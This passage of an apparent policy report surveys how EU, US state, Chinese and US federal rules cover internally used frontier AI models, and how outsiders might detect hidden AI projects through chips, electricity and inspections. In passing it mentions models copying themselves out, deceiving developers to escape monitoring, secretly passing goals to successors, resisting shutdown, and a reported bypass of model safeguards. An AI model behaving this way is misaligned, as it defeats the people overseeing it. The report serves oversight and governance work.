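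The Act's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to send the Commission a report before release. They also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including one in which a model copies itself out of the company. The code therefore requires some checks during training, but mainly for models that a company intends to sell.

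The Act does not apply to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes. This exemption depends on the system's purpose rather than its owner, so it also covers a private contractor's system for an army. Civilian ministries are not exempt, and the Act would apply to a military system if the police started to use it. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so the Commission could not inspect a French military model even if it suspected a fault. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

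### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as "large" and have extra duties.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety report on a model only when they deploy it, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A model used only internally therefore needs no report. However, a large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks from its internal models, including the risk that a model evades its overseers. Every three months, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks.

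This is more than European law clearly requires for an internal model, but it provides little supervision. The developer can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by telling the office in writing. The office sees a summary, which it must keep confidential, and has no power to test the model or order the developer to do anything. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosures and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before the law passed. One million dollars is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

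Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model or loss of control counts as such an incident only if it kills or injures somebody. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may not have met this definition, because no one was hurt and it is debatable whether a hacking test is designed to provoke agents to hide their tracks.

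New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, which could let it close some gaps without a new statute. The act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, which could include a model used only inside its developer's New York office. Incident reports will have to state whether the incident involved internal use, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

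New York's RAISE Act also exempts academic research and the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed computing centre for universities, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version lacks the independent audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

Illinois requires large developers to send summaries of internal risks to the state's emergency management agency, and to report incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to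 Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor will check whether the company complies with the law and cannot stop a training run, but an outsider will at least have a legal reason to examine the company.

Two other Californian proposals would also use private inspectors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers a defence in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would make AI auditors enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. Neither would force a developer to give anyone access to an internal model.

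Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the three states' laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which means nearly every major developer in the world.

However, a laboratory funded by investors that sells nothing falls below the revenue threshold, so it is not a large developer no matter how much computing power it has, unless a bigger company controls it. It would have to report critical incidents but not send California summaries of internal risks. Such a company is plausible, since Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, announced in 2024 that it would sell nothing until it had built superintelligence.

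### China

China's main rules for developers of chatbots and similar systems are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A model used only internally, including one at a state laboratory, is therefore more clearly outside the Chinese measures than outside the European ones.

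The developer of a publicly available service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials can demand details of the training data and algorithm, and can suspend the service. Much of this checking concerns political content.

Separate research ethics rules, in force since December 2023, apply to some work before release. Institutions must get outside experts to review certain research, including highly autonomous decision systems for uses that endanger safety or health. A frontier model might qualify, but the rules were not written to address loss of control, and the institution's own ethics committee decides first.

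The Chinese government has more power over companies than these texts suggest. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist the intelligence services, and the Communist Party can halt a company's plans without using an AI rule. The Chinese government could probably find out about a domestic company's internal model and stop it faster than the US government could, but this power would not restrain a project that the Chinese government itself wanted to hurry.

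### Voluntary review in Washington

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs that were planned or under way. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), brought back part of the idea as a voluntary arrangement. Federal agencies design classified tests of AI models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are skilled enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organisations that get it early. The order states that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or clearance.

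The draft from May would have allowed 90 days, but some companies had wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump put off signing the draft after complaints from the industry and from David Sacks, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

The 30 days are counted back from a model's release, so the period can't be calculated for a model that stays in-house. Developers may ask the NSA to classify a model that is still in development, but they don't have to. The tests also concern hacking, so a misaligned model with mediocre hacking skills would not be covered.

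The administration finished the detailed framework on 1 August but has not published it. Semafor reports that officials discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what the government tests for or what it does with a bad result.

The White House Accord of 29 September covers more, on paper. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent evaluator checks it again, and a board committee oversees it all. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the ceremony but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

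The accord is unusual in mentioning alignment during training, when a developer has the best chance of correcting a misaligned model. But it is not legally enforceable, each company picks its own evaluator, and the evaluator reports to the company's board. If an evaluator found a dangerous model, the accord would not require anyone to tell the government.

### The order to Anthropic

The US government's most forceful intervention relied on export law. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off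 both models for everyone.

The government reportedly acted after another American company warned officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards. Users who bypassed them could get the models to find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5.

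Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters about sales of chip technology to China. This one cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

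The second ground fits poorly because the letter covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Germans. A bigger problem is that using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but somebody who types a question into Claude sees only the answer, not the source code or the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now.

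The regulations don't count giving a foreign national a finished program as a deemed export, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The department could reasonably worry that a foreign rival will distill a model from its answers, and argue that access therefore amounts to transfer, but that would depart from how the regulations treat the similar case of finished programs. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

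The letter's order is easiest to defend where it covers internal models, because an employee who works directly with the weights does receive the technology. But this part of the order would not stop a project. American citizens and permanent residents could continue working on it, and the company could give more of the work to the model itself.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Purely internal models | The state's own projects | Who may inspect | What they can order |
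|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Mostly no; arguable if essential to a product | Civilian ones, but not military or national-security ones | European Commission and its experts | Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California SB 53 | Yes, through a framework, summaries and incident reports | No federal projects | Nobody | Nothing; courts can impose fines up to $1 million |
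| California SB 813 and AB 1405, as introduced | Only if the developer volunteers | No | Private certifiers and auditors | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, at least for incident reports | No federal projects; Empire AI is exempt | No outside auditor; a state office receives reports | Fines up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, through summaries and audits | No federal projects | Independent auditors from 2028 | Nothing; courts can impose fines up to $3 million for repeat violations |
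| China's generative AI measures | No | Only services for the public | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Corrections or suspension of a service |
| US order of 2 June | Only if the developer volunteers | No | NSA and other agencies, by consent | Nothing |
| White House Accord | Yes, as a promise | No | An evaluator the company chooses | Nothing |
| Export letter to Anthropic | Yes, for foreign staff | No | Nobody | A licence before any foreign national gets access |

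The American states have the clearest rules on internal models but cannot order a halt. The European Commission has strong powers but may not be able to use them until a model goes on sale. None of the regimes gives an outsider control over a military project.

### A model that stays inside a company

Suppose a large Californian developer finishes a very capable model in February 2027 and uses it only to design its successor. The first authority the company would have to tell is California's Office of Emergency Services, which would receive a summary of the company's risk assessment within about three months, or later if the company had chosen a longer schedule. Illinois would receive a similar summary.

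If a company finished models as quickly as Anthropic finished unreleased ones in 2026, it could have a new model ready within three months, before the state had read about the previous one.

An official alarmed by the summary would have few options. SB 53 lets the office pass critical incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but that clause does not mention the summaries of internal risks. Only staff with a specific need to know may see those summaries.

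If the model caused an incident that met the legal definitions, its developer would have to report it sooner, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. A model that secretly gave its successor a goal of its own would not cause such an incident until much later.

No American authority has a clear legal power to order the company to stop using the model. The commerce secretary is probably the first official who could order anything, but another export letter could only keep foreign nationals from using the model. The president might try the Defense Production Act, but how far that law reaches is contested. A state attorney general might ask a court to treat the model as a public nuisance, as attorneys general have done with polluters, but the state has no right to collect the evidence it would need. In practice, the company's management and board decide whether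 to stop.

A laboratory with no revenue would have to tell even fewer people, because it would not be required to send summaries to California or Illinois. The first notice might therefore come after someone had been hurt.

### A classified government project

If the Defense Department trains the model itself, with a private company as its contractor, the Constitution prevents states from directly regulating the department's operations. SB 53 also excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. For example, a contract that classified the model's test results would conflict with a duty to summarise them for a state office.

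Members of Congress would be the first outsiders to learn of the project. The Pentagon normally runs its most sensitive work as "special access programmes", which limit knowledge to people on a list. By law, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees and wait 30 days before it starts a new one. For some programmes, the defence secretary may restrict details to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. Intelligence agencies have a similar duty to inform the intelligence committees.

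These few legislators would be entitled to ask about alignment but would have hardly any staff to consult. They couldn't order a halt themselves. Congress could refuse to fund the project, but that would take a vote in both houses and probably enough votes to override a veto. The defence secretary and the president, who would have started the project, are the first people who could simply order it to stop.

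The defence secretary can, on national-security grounds, stop the department's inspector general from investigating a sensitive programme, though the inspector must then tell Congress so. An order to halt the programme would therefore require someone in the executive branch to change their mind.

### Employees who could raise the alarm

An authority that has no right to inspect a developer depends on insiders to report what they see. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing an employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed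 the person anyway.

The special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on the training team who found evidence of a hidden goal would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. But training a dangerous model is not in itself illegal. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, and no one gets special protection for going to a newspaper.

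Illinois also protects employees who raise concerns, while New York dropped its version. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and it allows them to go public in some cases, such as when there is an imminent danger. But it covers only reports of a breach, so the research exemption weakens this protection too. A bill that US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would create a federal protection for AI workers.

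Someone working on a classified intelligence project can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president for several weeks, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. The current director, Jay Clayton, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, so a complaint about a project he favoured might have to pass through his office.

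### Bills in Congress after the election

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Some of the proposals concern release, while others would cover training and internal use. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes most of the second group.

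| Proposal | Main sponsors or negotiators | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | | |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer, Lawler | Make developers submit covered models to the NSA for 30 days, plus a possible 30 more |
| Senate draft | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Let the government block unsafe models, with an appeal to a federal court |
| **Training and internal use** | | |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Let the commerce secretary suspend development, release or internal use if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
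| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Make companies able to shut their systems down, and let the homeland security secretary order this after certain catastrophes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Bar superintelligence and pause advanced development until a safety agency exists |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Khanna | Prohibit models capable of improving themselves until safeguards exist |

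The NSA review would be compulsory, unlike the one in Trump's order. According to the government-technology site MeriTalk, the review would examine whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The review would mostly test for misuse and would seldom catch misalignment.

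The Senate draft is broader because it would also create a legal duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want a vote on a separate bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems.

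The FRONTIER Act would make the biggest difference for the company with an internal model, because it would give the commerce secretary an explicit power that nobody has now, to halt internal use. The secretary would first have to find that the risk was imminent. That is hard to show for a model that behaves well in every test, and harder still without information from inside the company. According to Lau and colleagues, Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, which would supply some of the missing evidence. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

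A kill switch has a more limited use. It would help against a system already causing visible harm, if the system had not copied itself elsewhere or disabled the switch.

The scope of the superintelligence ban depends on how many of its criteria a system must meet. The criteria for superintelligence include being able to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when somebody tries to shut it down. Existing models have arguably met the first two. If a system must meet every criterion, the ban might apply too late, but if one or two are enough, it might cover products already on sale.

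The bills mainly concern private developers, and the classified project would probably remain a matter for the president and a few committee members.

Passing any of them will be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes, so the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 more votes in the House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on which ideas could become law.

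Congress could also leave internal models less regulated than they are today. The Senate draft would override state AI laws. If it passed in a form that dealt only with releases, it could abolish the summaries required by California and Illinois and put nothing in their place. Trahan's rewritten bill would override only state laws that were less strict than the bill itself.

### Favouring large companies and losing to China

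Small developers have reason to suspect that government reviews will favour their largest rivals. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its June framework for AI reviews. Officials had shown it to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, who can't prepare for a review without seeing its terms. The framework also lets a developer and the government choose together who gets a model early, which helps companies with good contacts in Washington.

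The letter to Anthropic followed a complaint from another American company. If officials can shut down a product by private letter, competitors have a motive to send them complaints. Just Security also mentions speculation that the government singled Anthropic out after the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk in February.

Most of this trouble comes from secrecy and discretion, which a statute could reduce by publishing the threshold, giving every developer the same deadline and allowing an appeal. Semafor's columnist defends the secrecy because the science of testing is immature and knowledge about cyber weapons should stay private. Those reasons justify hiding the test questions, but not the procedure. The state laws also spare small companies, since very few models yet exceed 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than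 200 by 2030, so legislators will have to raise the threshold periodically if they want to keep sparing small companies.

The other objection is that reviews would help China catch up. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, warned in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The longest review under the American AI Security Act would take 60 days, almost a third of America's lead of six and a half months.

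But a review before release doesn't delay research. While the NSA tested one model, the developer could use it internally and train the next, so its technical lead would stay the same. The developer would lose some sales, and American users would get each model up to two months later. The delays would not accumulate from one model to the next unless the government fell behind with its reviews.

This reply is much weaker for rules that halt training or internal use. Suspending training at every American company for two months would shorten the lead by up to two months. Supporters of a suspension have to argue that it would be rare, and that a lead matters little if the leader's model is misaligned.

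Compulsory notice would delay companies far less. If a company had to tell a federal regulator within a few days of first using a new model internally, it would lose almost no time in its competition with China, and the federal government would no longer have to wait three months for a summary sent to a state emergency office.

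## How outsiders could find a hidden project

Laws that require notice of a project don't help foreign governments, and they don't help anyone if the project is classified. In those cases, outsiders have to look for the chips, electricity, buildings and people that a large AI project needs.

How easy these are to find depends on the project's size, which analysts often measure in H100-equivalents. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as the AI processing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, which can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's total at around 20 million H100-equivalents near the end of 2025. A hidden project with 1.5% of that would have 300,000.

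### Chips, electricity and buildings

Chip purchases are usually one of the first traces of a hidden project, because a developer must order chips months before using them. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so a government that can read their sales records knows who bought most of the world's supply, while everyone else has to estimate.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip China had obtained through any channel. A companion article worked backwards from the compute Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. The second method gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as the first, and the two writers hadn't compared numbers beforehand. The companion article warns, and ChinaTalk acknowledges, that both estimates could still be wrong in ways that happen to cancel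 out.

A 10% error in that total would be 280,000 chips, nearly enough for the hidden project, and the real uncertainty is probably larger. Epoch's world total and ChinaTalk's count together imply that the United States has no more than about six times China's compute, while 80,000 Hours reports 16 times. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, about three times as many, but this count treats weak and strong chips alike. These figures differ in date and definition, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they are far too rough for an outsider to detect 300,000 missing chips.

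A sales record also identifies a chip's owner, who may not be its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use, which differs from how much they own because some mostly rent from cloud companies. Epoch also finds that frontier developers use a minority of the world's AI compute. Most chips therefore belong to or serve organisations that nobody suspects of building superintelligence.

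Public tenders sometimes reveal who is using AI chips or models. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI purchasing documents that the Chinese army published over three years. They indicate that the army is buying American chips, as well as AI models trained on American compute or distilled from American models. Tenders can appear before delivery, but they cover only the purchases that an army is willing to advertise.

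Electricity use is harder to disguise. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that. So 300,000 of them need around 400 megawatts, about as much as 350,000 American homes. Newer chips do more work per watt, but the project would still need enough power for a small city. The grid operator would usually know months or years ahead, because a connection of that size requires new equipment. A foreign government might not learn of the project until the site starts to give off heat.

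Thermal images can reveal equipment that a builder has not declared. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, published thermal images of xAI's data centre in Memphis, taken from an aircraft. They showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although xAI had applied for a permit for only 15. But aluminium smelters also give off a lot of heat, and a data centre that answers customers' questions can use as much power as one that trains a new model. Large training runs cause distinctive swings in power use, but detecting them would require a meter on the supply.

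Satellite images can show a data centre as soon as the ground is cleared, often a year or more before the computers arrive. According to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* (2026), Epoch AI researchers combine these images with building permits and other local legal documents to map American data centres and estimate their cost and power. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) did something similar for China. It found plans for more than 750 exaFLOPS of capacity, above the official targets. It also found 856 organisations involved in the construction, at least 88 of which had ties to the Chinese military, the defence industry or organisations under American sanctions. Strider sells this kind of intelligence, so it has an interest in alarming results, but the number of organisations shows how many suppliers and contractors might reveal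 a large programme.

Construction gives outsiders less warning when a project moves into an existing building. In 2024 xAI moved into a former appliance factory in Memphis and had 100,000 chips running about four months later. Outsiders can also get permit records much more easily in Tennessee than in a country that treats its data centres as military secrets.

A photograph of a data centre shows roughly how many chips could fit inside, but not whether they are serving a shopping site or training a system to do AI research. It shows even less about alignment, because the building could look the same whether the model inside obeys its developers or is deceiving them.

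### Staff and spies

A project also has to recruit people who know how to build frontier models. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission. He concluded that their work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it. If 50 well-known AI researchers left their jobs within a few months and nobody could say where they had gone, foreign governments would probably draw a similar conclusion.

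Researchers may stop publishing before a project has finished building. This clue was stronger in Flerov's time, because physicists normally published their results. AI companies already keep most of their best methods secret, so silence from their researchers is weak evidence of a hidden project.

Leaks become more likely as more people know about the project. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.1% chance per year of telling an outsider, independently of the others. With 2,000 people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. With 50 people, as in a project that has automated most of its research, it is about 5%. In reality, people influence one another, so an arrest may frighten hundreds into silence, or a scandal may lead several to talk. Still, the example suggests that automation could protect a secret better than strict rules would.

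A leak may come on the first day or never, but it is one of the few traces of a hidden project that can reveal misalignment, because an employee can describe failed safety tests or bring copies of the results. However, most employees will know only their own part of the work, and they cannot leak a fault that the developers have missed.

Intelligence agencies can combine all these clues with intercepted messages, informants and hacked files. They have found hidden projects before. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom. Their agencies had already watched the site for years. The plant did not begin enriching uranium until more than two years after the announcement.

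Outsiders have also missed some hidden projects. In the 1980s, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and checked the material Iraq had declared, while undeclared weapons work went on at the same site. Foreign governments learned the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, partly from a defector.

An AI project might leave outsiders less time than either case did. Iran needed years to build Fordow, install its centrifuges and enrich uranium, and each stage gave spies another chance to find it. A state could install AI chips in a few months, and might need only months more to turn a useful research system into a very dangerous one. A government that finds the project may also keep the discovery from its allies and the public to protect its source.

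### Counting the world's chips

If rival governments cooperated, they could compare sales records with what is actually in each data centre. The most detailed plan for doing so is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development together. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises how the count works:

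1. Large data-centre owners and their suppliers, including the chip factories, publicly declare their big purchases and sales. This starts with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million.
2. Analysts from many countries look for mismatches between the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites.
3. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents.
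4. About 1% of sales still lead nowhere, mostly because smugglers kept no records or because owners have scrapped the chips. Satellite images help to find half of these in unlisted data centres.
5. The two governments offer money and legal amnesty to anyone who hands over the rest.

Inspectors can check a company's declared chip purchases because the buyer and seller record the same transaction separately. If a factory reports that it shipped 50,000 chips to a company and the company declares 40,000, inspectors know to ask about the other 10,000. To go undetected, a false declaration has to match records all along the supply chain, and some of those records are kept in other countries.

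Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the best-known estimate, that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Its author, the blogger Scott Alexander, wrote some of the scenario's text and attributes the estimate to the AI Futures Project. Hamamoto points out that the scenario itself says only that neither side can be hiding more than about 1%.

The scenario's supplement on covert projects, quoted by a commenter in *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the true share lies outside it. A hidden share of 1.5% is slightly beyond the pessimistic end of the range. The supplement's middle estimate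 at the time was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.5% of the much larger stock it projects for 2029.

The AI Futures Project says its team disagreed about covert projects and remains very uncertain. The range also assumes that the American government carries out the plan competently. Most importantly, it describes what two governments could find after giving each other access to their suppliers' records and their data centres. Nobody has shown that outsiders could trace close to 98.5% of chips today.

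Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to the plan's claim that it needs no trust, because each side has to trust the first declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, among other things. The 98.5% figure depends most on the first declarations, which establish the total it is a percentage of. If a state-owned factory had left a year's production out of its books, the other side might trace nearly every declared chip and still miss hundreds of thousands.

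The supplement's estimate is also about a Chinese project hiding from the United States. An American project hiding from China looks harder to detect, since American companies design most advanced chips and the American government could reach their records before anyone else. *AI 2040* addresses this by placing inspectors from both countries at the factories. Without an agreement on inspections, China would have to rely on its spies and on the public sources that Epoch AI uses.

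### What the missing chips could train

The amount of training that a hidden project can do is the number of chips, multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the time. For 300,000 H100s running for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) at 40% of their top speed, the result is

300,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

GPT-4, released in 2023, is usually estimated to have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the project could do about 15 times as much computing in a month. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and many more have probably passed it since. The hidden project could train a model comparable to the largest of early 2025 every month, but it would be well behind the leaders of late 2026.

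Epoch's figure of 20 million chips is about a year old. If the world's stock has doubled since, 1.5% of it would be 600,000 chips, which could perform 6 × 10²⁶ operations in the same month. An open national effort would still be far larger. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that the United States could do a single training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027 if it pooled its resources.

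Nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would need. One possible figure is 4 × 10²⁸ operations, which a commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* attributes to the superintelligent system in *AI 2027*, an earlier AI Futures Project scenario that is also fictional. At the same speed and 40% use, the training time is as follows.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Where the number comes from | Operations in 30 days | Time to reach 4 × 10²⁸ |
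|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1.5% of Epoch's 20 million | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |
| 500,000 | The covert project in one branch of *AI 2040* | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6.3 years |
| 1,500,000 | The supplement's middle estimate | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 years |

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Unlike the table, that calculation includes the experiments needed to invent better methods, which use a lot of compute. But the table also assumes that methods never improve. The range from two years to ten is a reason to treat "more than a decade" cautiously, especially since the builder has five times as many chips in the AI Futures Project's middle estimate as in the table's first row.

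Known chips may be a bigger danger than hidden ones. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that if an agreement restricts research but lets data centres keep growing, a cheat could suddenly redirect a huge amount of compute. The thresholds in *AI 2040* imply a world stock of about 280 million H100-equivalents in 2029. On the same assumptions, a country with a third of those could perform 4 × 10²⁸ operations in about 12 days. A single training run probably couldn't use them all efficiently, but even at a tenth of the assumed efficiency, that many operations would take about four months.

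Davidson therefore worries that if detection takes several days, a violation might be nearly over by the time inspectors report it. He also doubts that monitoring would stay reliable if the violator could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in it. Even a perfect count of the world's chips would not solve this problem, because inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing.

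### Checks that the builder agrees to

The main unknown about a private American developer is also what its chips are doing, and another satellite image of a well-known data centre won't show that. Outsiders can learn much more if the developer lets them check.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. The first is to confirm that a builder has accurately described its declared work, including the results of any safety tests. The second is to confirm that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and is based on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts.

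The natural starting point is a registry that lists every advanced chip with its owner and location. Owners would have to report each sale, move or scrapping. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that chips also be able to prove where they are. A chip could do this by answering a signal from a computer at a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The reply doesn't show what the chip is being used for.

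In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit describes how inspectors could detect a hidden training run. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a complete log of every large training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that each saved record matched a logged run. They would then repeat short pieces of that run to make sure the log was genuine.

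Inspectors can find misuse by checking a small random sample of the registered chips. If 1% of those chips have worked on a forbidden run and inspectors pick 300 at random, the chance of picking at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The same 300 checks are enough whether the country owns a million chips or ten million. But inspectors can't pick a chip that is missing from the registry, so this method finds misuse at known sites and depends on the chip count for everything else.

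Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each is meant to be enough to verify an agreement by itself, so that the others would still work if one failed.

| Layer | How it works | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
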